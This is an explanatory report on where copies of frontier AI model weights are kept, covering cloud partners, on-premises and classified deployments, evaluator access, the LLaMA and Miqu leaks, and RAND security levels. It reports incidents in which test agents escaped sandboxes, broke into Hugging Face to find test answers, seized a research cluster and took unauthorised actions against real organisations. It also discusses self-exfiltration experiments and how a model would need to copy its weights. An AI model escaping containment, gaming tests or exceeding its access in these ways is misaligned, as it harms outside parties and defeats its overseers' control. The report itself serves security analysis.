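In the weight security appendix of its second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic again wrote that its ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document, the report explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers who use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for protecting against these attackers.

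Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at suppliers with varying levels of security, which gives attackers more places to try. This seems to conflict with Clinton's assurance that every cloud environment gets the same protection, but the two statements can both be true if ASL-3 sets a minimum that all suppliers meet and some exceed. Even so, each added supplier brings its own staff and mistakes, and a thief can target the weakest supplier.

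Anthropic also expects attackers to improve faster than defences as models become more capable. It expects theft to become more attractive as stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make models harder to exploit through the API, because a stolen copy has no such restrictions.

The appendix lists ten controls, which appear to be the same ten that Anthropic had listed in February. Most of them protect against somebody who comes in through Anthropic's own staff and accounts:

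- A second employee must approve requests for access to weights.
- Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights.
- Privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour.
- The cloud rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid.

These measures would do a lot to stop a criminal with a stolen password, but less to stop a cloud company's own administrators, who may not need an Anthropic account to reach the hardware. The device rule is also hard to reconcile with Amazon's description of Bedrock. If Amazon's team runs accounts that contain Claude's weights and Anthropic cannot enter those accounts, either people log in to them from devices Anthropic does not manage, or some further measure keeps the weights out of those people's reach.

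Two other controls restrict copying more directly. One blocks weights from being written to cloud storage outside Anthropic's security perimeter, and the other limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, which slows the theft of a multi-terabyte file. The storage rule works through the cloud provider's policy software, so Anthropic depends on the provider to enforce it. Neither control would stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. Anthropic included physical attacks among the threats it analysed in February, but none of the ten controls is a guard, a camera or a lock. Anthropic called the ten "notable" controls, so there may well be others.

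Readers of the public version cannot tell how far these measures reach into partners' data centres. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of the ten controls without identifying which six. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that the report covers events only up to 15 July, and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, could have requested an external review but had not.

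In one incident in the report, a supplier's workers broke the rules, although the supplier was not a cloud company. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms got hold of an API key by exploiting a weakness in a platform for collecting data. With it they could use several models, among them the restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and reported that nobody had reached the weights. If a cloud employee had copied the weights, cutting off a key would not have stopped them from using the copy.

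Using its own data centres would let Anthropic keep some copies without an outside landlord, but it would then be responsible for the guards and the hardware. It set a target of July 2027 for most of its planned security improvements, including those to physical security. In May, Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but in its October roadmap update it wrote that it planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". The October work focused mainly on prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow staff down, rather than on the physical controls that isolation would also require.

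## When do weights go to customers' or governments' own sites?

Some customers cannot send their text to a commercial cloud. A bank may have to keep certain records in its own building, and intelligence agencies work on networks that aren't connected to the internet. To sell to these customers, a developer has to put a full copy of the weights in a building or on a network it does not control.

Developers were slow to let customers host the weights of closed frontier models. In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Gemini 2.5 Pro as the first such model that customers would be able to run on their own premises, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI did not support this for their latest models. By December 2026, Amazon was offering both companies' models for use in customers' data centres.

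### What buyers want and what developers give up

Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) lists three kinds of customer that need to keep some data on site: public bodies, heavily regulated industries, and organisations in countries with strict data laws. Other customers have spare floor space and electricity at a time when AI chips are scarce. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) adds organisations that restrict outside processing of their source code.

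How much control the developer loses depends mainly on whether the site is connected to the developer's systems. Anthropic could quickly cut off the contractors who misused an API key, but it could not have done so on an air-gapped network (one with no connection to outside systems). On such a network, the developer learns of misuse only if the customer reports it, and someone has to bring in every update. The developer can withdraw the model only with the customer's cooperation or through a limit built into the installation beforehand.

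On a connected site, the supplier can update the model or switch it off remotely, but the developer may still be unable to watch for misuse. Amazon promises on-site customers that model providers have no access to their content. Anthropic therefore cannot read their prompts to look for misuse such as work on a biological weapon, though automatic filters could run on the site.

Buyers see the same controls as a weakness. Cornelißen (2026) argues in *Claude on-premises* that a customer of Amazon's service has the system on its own site, but Amazon and Anthropic still control access to it. If they change their terms or the US bans the export, the customer cannot keep running the model on its own, so Cornelißen recommends open models to anyone who needs that independence. But a customer with that independence would hold a copy that the developer could not withdraw, so no contract can fully satisfy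 both the buyer and the developer.

### OpenAI's o3 at a nuclear weapons laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 30 January that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* said that Microsoft was a partner in the work and that researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share the machine. insideHPC's *Los Alamos and OpenAI Partner on National Security* (2025) reported that Venado would move to a secure, classified network. NNSA (2025), which oversees the three laboratories, announced on 28 August that Venado had made the move and was running the models. Los Alamos National Laboratory identified the model as o3.

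The weights of o3 must be on Venado itself, because the announcements describe the model as running on Venado's own chips, and a machine on a classified network cannot simply call OpenAI's public API. Three laboratories share the machine, so they need only one site between them.

According to the announcements, the move to the classified network happened before o3 launched there. If the files arrived after the move, somebody either carried them in on drives or sent them through a one-way gateway, a device that lets data into a network but not out. Carrying them is practical because a 4-terabyte model fits on one drive. Sending it through a one-gigabit-per-second gateway would take about nine hours (32 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion per second).

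The delivery drive holds another copy of the weights, which is temporarily outside both the developer's and the customer's systems. Encrypting the drive and sending the key separately would prevent anyone who found it from reading the weights. A drive that has been connected to a classified system normally cannot go back to an unclassified one, so the laboratory would have to keep or destroy it. When the model is withdrawn, OpenAI likewise could not expect to collect Venado's disks, which may also hold government secrets, and would have to rely on the laboratory to erase them.

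Updates are also slower. When the laboratory announced that o3 was running, it called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier.

### Gemini on hardware that Google does not own

Google sells on-site Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs at customers' sites. It comes in connected and air-gapped versions. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes the connected version as running on hardware that Google manages inside the customer's data centre. Google Cloud has said that customers can buy the Nvidia machines for Gemini from Google or through other sellers, and that an installation can range from one server to hundreds of racks.

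SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists early adopters, most of them outside the United States. They include three Singaporean government bodies (the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, GovTech Singapore and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency) and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI. Some early adopters may only have run a trial, so they may not all have a copy of the weights today.

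In April 2026 the American hosting company Cirrascale began offering Gemini from its own data centres, with or without an outside connection, according to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026). Cirrascale's Driggers says in a reposted interview, *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, that Cirrascale or its customer owns the hardware and that the full model, including its weights, is "completely outside of Google". Gemini's weights can therefore be kept in a building that belongs to neither Google nor the final customer.

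Google's main protection is confidential computing. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* pairs this with remote attestation, in which a machine proves what software it is running. According to the interview, the model also vanishes when somebody pulls the plug. This is true of the weights in chip memory, but an air-gapped server has to restart after a power cut. If it can restart without a new delivery from Google, an encrypted copy of the weights must have survived on the site, along with some way of unlocking it. Otherwise, Google has to deliver the weights again after every power cut. Customers would probably prefer the arrangement that keeps a copy on the site.

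### Claude and OpenAI's models in Amazon's AI Factories

Amazon announced on 2 December 2026 that Claude could run in customers' own data centres for the first time, through AWS AI Factories, a service then a year old. The customer supplies the building and power, while Amazon installs and runs the chips, storage and software. A group of organisations, such as several agencies of one government, can share an installation. *Pour la première fois, Claude d'Anthropic peut tourner dans le data center* (Business Quarter and Boero, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models are available the same way.

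Business Quarter reports that each of these sites stays linked to a parent Amazon region for management, while customers' data remain on site unless they choose otherwise. The weights probably arrive over the same link, since new models become available on site when they appear in Amazon's regions. Cornelißen found no description by Amazon or Anthropic of Claude running at these sites without a network. But when Amazon first announced AI Factories in 2025, it described them as suitable for work up to Top Secret, which would normally require separation from the commercial cloud.

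Amazon says it meets security requirements set by Anthropic. It relies on Nitro v7, its latest security hardware, which is meant to provide "Zero Operator Access", meaning that nobody, including Amazon's staff, can read what the customer is processing. Cornelißen found no independent check of this claim. The claim is about protecting the customer's prompts from Amazon, whereas Anthropic needs to protect the weights from the customer's staff, who have physical access to the machines. The same isolation could protect both. According to Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, Amazon credits Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic agreed to on-site use.

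It is too early to count these sites as holding Claude. Amazon says the Turkish bank Akbank and two Brazilian companies, the legal-technology firm Forlex and the oil producer Petrobras, are "looking to" install it. Wheatley (2026) writes in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* that Akbank is already using it, but Amazon's wording is more cautious. A new installation takes three to six months once the building is ready, so a customer starting from nothing in December would not have Claude before March 2027. A customer that already had an AI Factory could have it much sooner.

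Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are available on site, but Wheatley reports that Fable is limited to certain regions. Anthropic may be reluctant to send its strongest public model everywhere, though export rules or a shortage of suitable chips would also explain the limit. Location matters because a host government can seize a building. Amazon could then cut the management link, but the machines would still be there, and the weights would be safe only if the encryption held.

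The planned sites may become very large. Amazon is building an "AI Zone" with up to 150,000 chips inside a data centre owned by HUMAIN, a Saudi company. The plan shows that Saudi Arabia will have room for frontier models, but it is not evidence that any closed developer's weights are there.

### Classified clouds

Governments can also rent a cloud that is cut off from the commercial one. AWS runs a Top Secret cloud on dedicated infrastructure for US intelligence and defence agencies, and a separate Secret cloud authorised for data up to the Secret level. Amazon operates the hardware in both. Anthropic lists its national security models there, so copies of Claude's weights are almost certainly in at least one of them.

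A commercial replica cannot serve users on these networks, so a model offered at both Secret and Top Secret needs its own stored files and replicas at each level. With one stored file and two replicas per level, there are six copies, even if only a few hundred analysts use the model. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing capacity for US government customers across its two classified clouds and GovCloud, the regions it reserves for less sensitive government work.

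A government platform, like a cloud company, can offer a model without storing its weights. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for a Pentagon platform with 3 million users. The custom version might have different weights or only different settings, and the number of users doesn't indicate how many copies of the weights exist.

### Apple's use of Gemini

A device maker could put another developer's weights in its own data centres. For a time, Apple seemed about to do this with Gemini. Apple and Google said in a January statement (Google, 2026) that Apple's AI features would stay on Apple's own devices and servers. Press reports collected in *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* described a 1.2-trillion-parameter Gemini model, modified to run on Apple's servers, under a cloud computing contract rather than a licence.

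By June the plan appeared to have changed, with The Next Web reporting that the 1.2-trillion-parameter model ran on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini*, citing Apple's paper, says that only AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the most capable of Apple's three server models, runs this way. So the largest Gemini-based model seems to have stayed on Google's machines, with Apple as the customer. Apple's own data centres probably hold the two smaller server models.

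Apple also puts models on phones, which gives every owner physical access to a copy, but the 1.2-trillion-parameter model is too large for a phone. At 8 bits per weight, it would take up 1,200 gigabytes, and the iPhones that run Apple's most demanding on-device model have 12 gigabytes of memory.

### How the arrangements compare

The entries on arrival and removal are mostly inferences from how such systems work.

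| Where the model runs | Who runs the hardware | How weights arrive | Main protection | How they could be removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venado (o3) | Los Alamos | On drives or through a one-way gateway | Classified network and guarded site | Laboratory erases or destroys the disks |
| Google Distributed Cloud, connected | Google | Over the network | Confidential computing | Google deletes them remotely |
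| Google Distributed Cloud, air-gapped | Depends on the contract | On drives or already loaded on the server | Confidential computing and isolation | Someone on site erases the files or keys |
| AWS AI Factory | Amazon | From the parent region | Nitro v7 | Amazon deletes them remotely or removes the machines |
| Amazon's classified clouds | Amazon | On drives or through a one-way gateway | Isolation and cleared staff | Amazon erases them under government rules |
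| Apple's largest Gemini-based model | Google | Within Google's cloud | Apple's privacy design on Google's servers | Google or Apple deletes them |

### Is a guarded government site safer than a commercial cloud?

A single copy of the weights may well be safer on a classified government network than with its developer. Anthropic admits that no frontier developer can yet keep out the most capable states, which classified networks are designed to resist. An overseas intruder cannot download 4 terabytes of weights from a machine with no outside connection. Thieves would need an insider, and staff at a nuclear weapons laboratory have security clearances and work behind guards.

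People with clearances can still take secrets, however, as Edward Snowden did in 2013 when, as a cleared contractor, he took a large collection of classified files from the US National Security Agency. Each new site also adds administrators, repair technicians and equipment suppliers whom the developer did not choose and may not be allowed to know about. If a copy goes missing, the government might have reasons not to tell the developer.

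The larger problem is that a government copy is normally an extra one. OpenAI did not take o3 off its commercial servers when Los Alamos installed it. Suppose thieves have a 5 per cent chance per year of getting a model from the commercial cloud and a 1 per cent chance of getting it from a government site, and that the two risks are independent. The chance that they get it from at least one is:

1 − 0.95 × 0.99 = 5.95 per cent

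In this example, adding the government site makes theft more likely, even though the site is five times safer than the cloud. The site would lower the risk only if it replaced the commercial copies, as it could for a model that a developer builds only for government use.

One extra site at that standard adds a small risk, which is worth accepting to give a government a model it could not otherwise use. Twenty would raise the combined risk to about 22 per cent, and a bank's data centre is unlikely to be as well guarded as Los Alamos. The risks at these sites are also partly linked. If many of them rely on Nitro v7, or on the same confidential computing hardware, a single flaw could expose the weights at all of them, and the air-gapped sites would be the slowest to receive a fix.

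## Do evaluation sandboxes and outside testers hold weights?

Developers rarely have to give outside testers a model's weights, because most tests of what a model can do only require sending it text and reading the answers. Banks and weapons laboratories, by contrast, want a model on their own premises so that they can use it there. Whether sandboxes and testers hold weights became a more pressing question in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during security tests.

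### Where the commands run and where the weights are

To test a model's hacking or programming skills, evaluators usually run it as an agent, which can issue commands to a computer and see the results. That computer is the sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions. The weights are normally on separate inference servers, and a program called the harness passes text between the two:

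1. The harness sends the task to the inference servers.
2. The model, running on those servers, replies with text that includes a command.
3. The harness runs the command in the sandbox.
4. The harness sends the output back to the inference servers as more text, and the cycle repeats until the model finishes or runs out of time.

Evaluators can start thousands of sandboxes without putting weights in any of them. The only extra copies are whatever replicas the developer needs to handle the traffic.

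An agent that escapes from its sandbox can run commands on new machines, but its weights stay on the inference servers, and the developer can stop the model by shutting down those servers or revoking access. Any programs the agent has left on other machines may keep running, as ordinary malware would, but they can no longer get new instructions from the model. To run without its developer, the model would have to gain access to a system that holds its weights and copy them, possibly several terabytes, to a machine with enough chips.

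In some tests the weights are much closer to the commands:

- Testers can download an open-weight model and run it on the same machine as the sandbox.
- Researchers who study a model's internal workings often run their code on the machines that have the weights loaded.
- On an air-gapped network, such as the one at Los Alamos, the sandbox and the inference servers have to share the network, though they can still be separate machines.
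- An agent that helps with AI research may need to train or convert models, so its account may be able to read weights.

The last case is likely to become more common as agents do more of the developers' research. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of "human and automated accounts" with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data.

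Some reports of models copying their own weights come from tests that contained no real weights. In experiments that Apollo Research published in December 2024, a few models tried to copy their supposed weights to another server, but the files were dummies that the researchers had planted.

### Did any weights move in the 2026 incidents?

The most serious incident began inside OpenAI in July 2026. Agents running an unreleased research model, and others running GPT-5.6 Sol, were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards. They got onto the internet from sandboxes that were supposed to prevent it, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

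OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers and took credentials, four private code repositories and some private data. It lists no model weights, OpenAI's or anyone else's, among the items taken. The largest file for which it gives a size was 731 megabytes, and the 4-terabyte model used as an example throughout would be more than 5,000 times larger. Stealing weights also doesn't appear to have been the agents' goal. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

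This is good evidence that no weights left, but OpenAI never explicitly rules it out. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 secrets, including credentials, from a cloud secret-storage service. The cluster supported OpenAI's virtual machines, and the company has not said whether any of the secrets could have given access to weights. Keeping sandboxes and weights on separate machines protects the weights only if credentials from the sandbox systems don't also work on the systems that hold the weights.

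OpenAI's response gives a rare view of how a closed developer's copies are spread. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all workloads that used this family of research models, and had locked down the weights. Six days later, they found and shut down a checkpoint from the same family that they had missed, which had been receiving little traffic. OpenAI put the affected checkpoints in restricted storage and removed "available copies" from their original research locations, so there had evidently been copies in more than one place. It also began rekeying the checkpoints, which normally means changing the encryption keys.

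Anthropic's incidents took place in test environments built by Irregular, an outside security company. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the first three cases, and that the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. This is a clearer answer than OpenAI's, but Anthropic gave it before discovering a fourth incident, from January 2026, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later assessed all four and found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks, though it had not yet studied the fourth in the same depth.

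The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in its own sandboxes. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test on seven models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no attempt to break out of the sandbox. Neither its report nor OpenAI's account (2026) of these tests and a separate incident at Irregular mentions weights.

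AISI and Irregular ran the sandboxes, but they may not have held the weights. Anthropic's rules for outside partners, published after the incidents, suggest that partners normally don't. By default, the rules allow a cyber test's sandbox only one outside connection, to the model's API, and they require partners to keep the API keys outside the sandbox. A partner with the weights on its own machines would not need that connection.

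### What access do testers get?

For tracking copies, whose machines run the model matters more than how much of it a tester can see. Researchers often sort access by how much testers can see, though. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, a 2026 paper, uses three levels. Black-box access only lets testers send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning and limited readings from inside the model, and white-box access extends to the weights and the full internal calculations.

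| Access | What the tester can do | Where the weights are |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Send text and read answers | Developer's or cloud partner's servers |
| API with safeguards removed | The same, but with fewer refusals or filters | The same servers |
| Fine-tuning or internal readings through an interface | Train a variant, or see some of the numbers the model computes | The same servers, plus a variant or adapter for each fine-tuning |
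| Supervised work on the developer's premises | Whatever the developer permits, possibly including work on the weights | Developer's systems |
| Transfer of weights | Anything the tester has the skill and chips to do | Tester's systems as well |

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current outside evaluations use black-box access. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results depend heavily on their prompting skill. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do.

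Testers can get most of these benefits without holding the weights. The developer can fine-tune the model on the tester's data, or run the tester's code on its own machines and send back the results. RAND proposed a similar restricted interface for a company's own researchers. Such an interface needs limits, because detailed readings of the model reveal more about its weights than ordinary answers do.

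Developers have strong reasons to prefer this arrangement. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) cites the commercial value of the weights, the risk of misuse and national security. It also argues that even some of a developer's own staff may need to be denied access to the weights.

Public accounts of what the main testing bodies receive are patchy, but they all describe something short of a transfer:

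- **UK AISI** can switch off developers' cyber filters as a trusted testing partner. In AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.
- **US CAISI**, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works with the same two companies. Whittaker, in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, mentions "deep system access" provided by developers. Anthropic's own September 2025 account of its work with both institutes lists unprotected versions of its models and direct access to the scores its safety filters produce, but no files of weights.
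- **METR and Redwood Research**, two independent research organisations, sent three researchers to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).
- **METR** also has an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It can read transcripts and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. Anthropic had earlier said the review would let METR sample from the relevant models.

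The Decoder reports that METR wants more access in future investigations, with investigators able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data with automated classifiers. A developer could provide all of this on its own systems. METR also thinks it would help to remove parts of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. Retraining a full-size model for each of these experiments would create new sets of weights, but they could stay on the developer's machines.

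None of these organisations is publicly known to hold the weights of a closed frontier model. Secret arrangements are possible, especially for government testing on classified networks.

Remote access also lets the developer decide whether testing happens at all. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents, then resumed them under the new rules. In September 2026 it declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. A tester with its own copy would be more independent, but the developer could not be sure of getting that copy back, as with copies held by customers.

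### Testing a model inside an enclave

Testers keep some questions secret because a developer that sees them in advance can train its model to answer them, and because questions about weapons may themselves be dangerous. According to *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), traditionally either the testers show the developer their questions or the developer gives the testers the weights.

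A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer protected by confidential computing, could remove the need for either. In a typical design, the developer and the tester each encrypt their material and agree on the code that will run. The enclave receives the keys only after it proves, through attestation, that it is running that code. It then runs the test and releases only the results both sides agreed to share.

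In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined worked with UK AISI and Anthropic on a small, early test of secure enclaves. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the test as using Nvidia H100 chips and an open-source model in place of Claude. The model was GPT-2, and the questions came from a public biology dataset, so neither side risked a real secret. GPT-2's largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up 3 gigabytes at 16 bits each and fit easily on one chip. Holding 4 terabytes of weights would take at least 50 H100s, and the enclave would have to protect all the chips and the connections between them.

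In August 2026 Google announced a trial with a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two organisations tested the model through OpenMined's software. AVERI used unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. Neither organisation could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the answers.

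The trial shows that enclave testing works for at least one commercial model, but it is weaker evidence that enclaves protect weights. The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the weights never had to leave the company's machines, and the trial didn't test whether an enclave could protect them from a hostile owner of the hardware. Google took less risk than a developer that sent its weights to a government laboratory. Flash-Lite is also one of Google's smaller models.

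An enclave still holds a copy of the model, since the model has to be loaded there, but the tester never gets a usable one. In principle, an enclave could also allow much deeper testing, with the tester's code reading the model's internal calculations and releasing only a score. Somebody would have to check that the code did not smuggle out weights in its results, but limiting the size of the results would help. If each run could release at most 1 megabyte, taking 4 terabytes of weights would require 4 million runs.

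The US may try this next. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the assets of both developers and data owners.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires developers that sign it to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they searched early and found nobody suitable.

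The Code requires developers to give evaluators "adequate" access, including, where appropriate, to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Developers must also consider the security risks of this access and add suitable protections.

These demands do not oblige a developer to hand over weights. For independent testing after release, the Code lets developers provide access through an API, on-site work, hardware they supply or a public download. On-site work and supplied hardware could put weights on machines set aside for testing, and for an unreleased model the developer would have to list those machines in the copy registry the Code also requires. Developers and evaluators could reasonably disagree about what counts as "adequate". For example, a developer could offer readings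 of the model's internals through an interface, and an evaluator could object that the interface blocked the test it most needed.

### The LLaMA and Miqu leaks

The best-known leaks of model weights started with copies that developers had deliberately given to outsiders.

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a family of four models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights only to researchers who applied and were approved, and they could download a complete copy and keep it on their own machines. On 3 March somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Nobody has publicly established where the leaked copy came from.

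The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file can also send pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The four models had about 117 billion parameters in total and took up about 235 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which a home computer could store. Another user proposed adding the link to LLaMA's official page on the code-sharing site GitHub, supposedly to save Meta bandwidth. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that could run a 4-bit version of the smallest model on a laptop.

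Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them. The requests made the files harder to find, but people who had already downloaded them could keep them and share them again. The leaked models mattered much less after Meta released the more capable Llama 2 for anyone to download that July.

A model from the French developer Mistral leaked through a customer. On 28 January 2024, an account called Miqu Dev uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, and users soon noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer. Mistral had made the model by further training Llama 2 so that it could quickly start working with a few selected customers.

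The leaked files were quantised to at most about 5 bits per weight, but this did little to limit their use. Other people converted them back to a 16-bit format, which made the model easier to fine-tune but could not restore the lost precision. The copy also carried a watermark to distinguish it from other copies, but this did not stop anyone from running it. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral. He did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files, and removal would not have affected the copies people had already downloaded.

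Meta's approach was riskier because it gave the weights to so many people. If each recipient had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 per cent with 1,000 recipients (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) but only 0.5 per cent with five. A developer that sent weights to a handful of vetted testers would therefore run a much lower risk than Meta did. But Mistral had also chosen its customers selectively, and an employee at one of them still made the model public.

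## What do standards, laws and company commitments say about limiting and counting copies?

Published rules rarely set a maximum number of copies of a model's weights. Meta and Mistral chose for themselves how many outsiders to share their weights with, and developers of closed models still have almost as much freedom. Most rules restrict who can make a copy or specify how the developer must protect it. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a registry of every place where a developer stores weights.

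### RAND's rules on storing and copying

RAND's benchmark for each of its five security levels lists measures that a developer would probably need to reach that level. The benchmarks contain some of the most detailed public rules on copies. But RAND offers them for rough calibration, not as a standard, and nobody certifies that a company meets one.

SL1 places few limits on copies. The developer keeps its weights mainly in an ordinary cloud provider's data centres, encrypts them as best it can and logs who opens them.

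At SL2, weights may be stored only on servers, not on laptops or other local devices. The developer encrypts every copy at 256-bit strength and keeps the keys in a dedicated management system. RAND accepts regular searches for untracked copies at this level, but a search finds only the copies that exist that day. If the security team searched on the 1st of each month, a researcher could copy a model to an unprotected server on the 2nd and delete it on the 20th without anyone noticing.

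At SL3, a developer needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, each time it sets up a new data centre or duplicates a production model. Each approval covers a number of copies that the developer has to set in advance, and the developer monitors and records the copying. The developer may give at most 20 people the ability to make copies. RAND doesn't suggest a number of copies, so a developer with a few large sites could comply whether it kept five copies or five thousand.

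Executives could not individually approve every copy that software makes. Meta's training system may pass a full training state through host memory about 80 times a day, and serving systems start and stop replicas as demand changes. The rule can work for such systems only if one approval covers a whole system up to a set number of copies, such as 40 replicas at a particular site, which RAND's wording seems to allow.

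SL3 also bars third-party services from accessing the weights and bars developers from sharing the machines that store them with other organisations. Weights in a cloud must be on a network dedicated to sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud rather than standard AWS. A developer that rents whole machines and controls the keys could probably meet the rule on sharing. Bedrock is harder to reconcile with SL3 because Amazon's team runs the accounts that serve Claude, many of them in ordinary commercial regions. RAND leaves open whether a cloud host counts as a "third-party service". If it does, a developer that sells its models through Bedrock does not meet this part of SL3, although one estimate puts the frontier developers at roughly that level.

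RAND also suggests ways to stop people from copying a model piece by piece. One option at SL3 lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits how much data can come out, for example to less than 1 per cent of the weights' size per year in total. For the 4-terabyte model used as an example throughout, that is 40 gigabytes. RAND suggests an allowance of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. The two suggestions conflict for a model of this size, because researchers using 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 15 per cent of the weights' size.

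A thief may not need the whole model file. RAND recommends assuming that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its real size, since a 4-bit version or only part of the weights might be good enough. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could collect a tenth of the example model, 400 gigabytes, in eight months, while one dishonest researcher would need 33 years.

### What changes at SL4 and SL5

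SL4 requires the developer to keep weights in protected setups that are physically separate from its other systems. A setup can be one server or a whole data centre, and a developer can have several, each with its own copy. Hardware such as a low-capacity cable limits the total data leaving them each year to perhaps 5 per cent of the size of the weights. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these rules, though a more specialised service might.

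RAND's SL4 also calls for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for unclassified cloud services. One of these controls, CM-12, requires an organisation to document where the information it chooses is located and which parts of its systems store and process it. If the developer chose model weights, this record would amount to a copy registry, covering machines that have a model loaded as well as those that store the files.

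At SL5, all copies except those in production go on a network with no outside connection. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave that network by any route, including drives and paper. At that rate, removing a 4-terabyte model would take 80 months.

Production copies need a connection to users, so RAND proposes putting them in sealed devices that can run or fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in existence. A public service would need many of them, so even SL5 sets no maximum number of copies and relies instead on making each production copy very hard to extract.

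### Where the experts disagreed

RAND interviewed 32 experts for the report. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

Experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The SL3 benchmark looks like a compromise. Besides the 20 people who can make copies, it allows 50 to work directly with weights on an isolated network and 100 to run code under an output limit. The experts also disagreed about output limits, which some considered very useful and easy to work under and others considered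 ineffective and disruptive.

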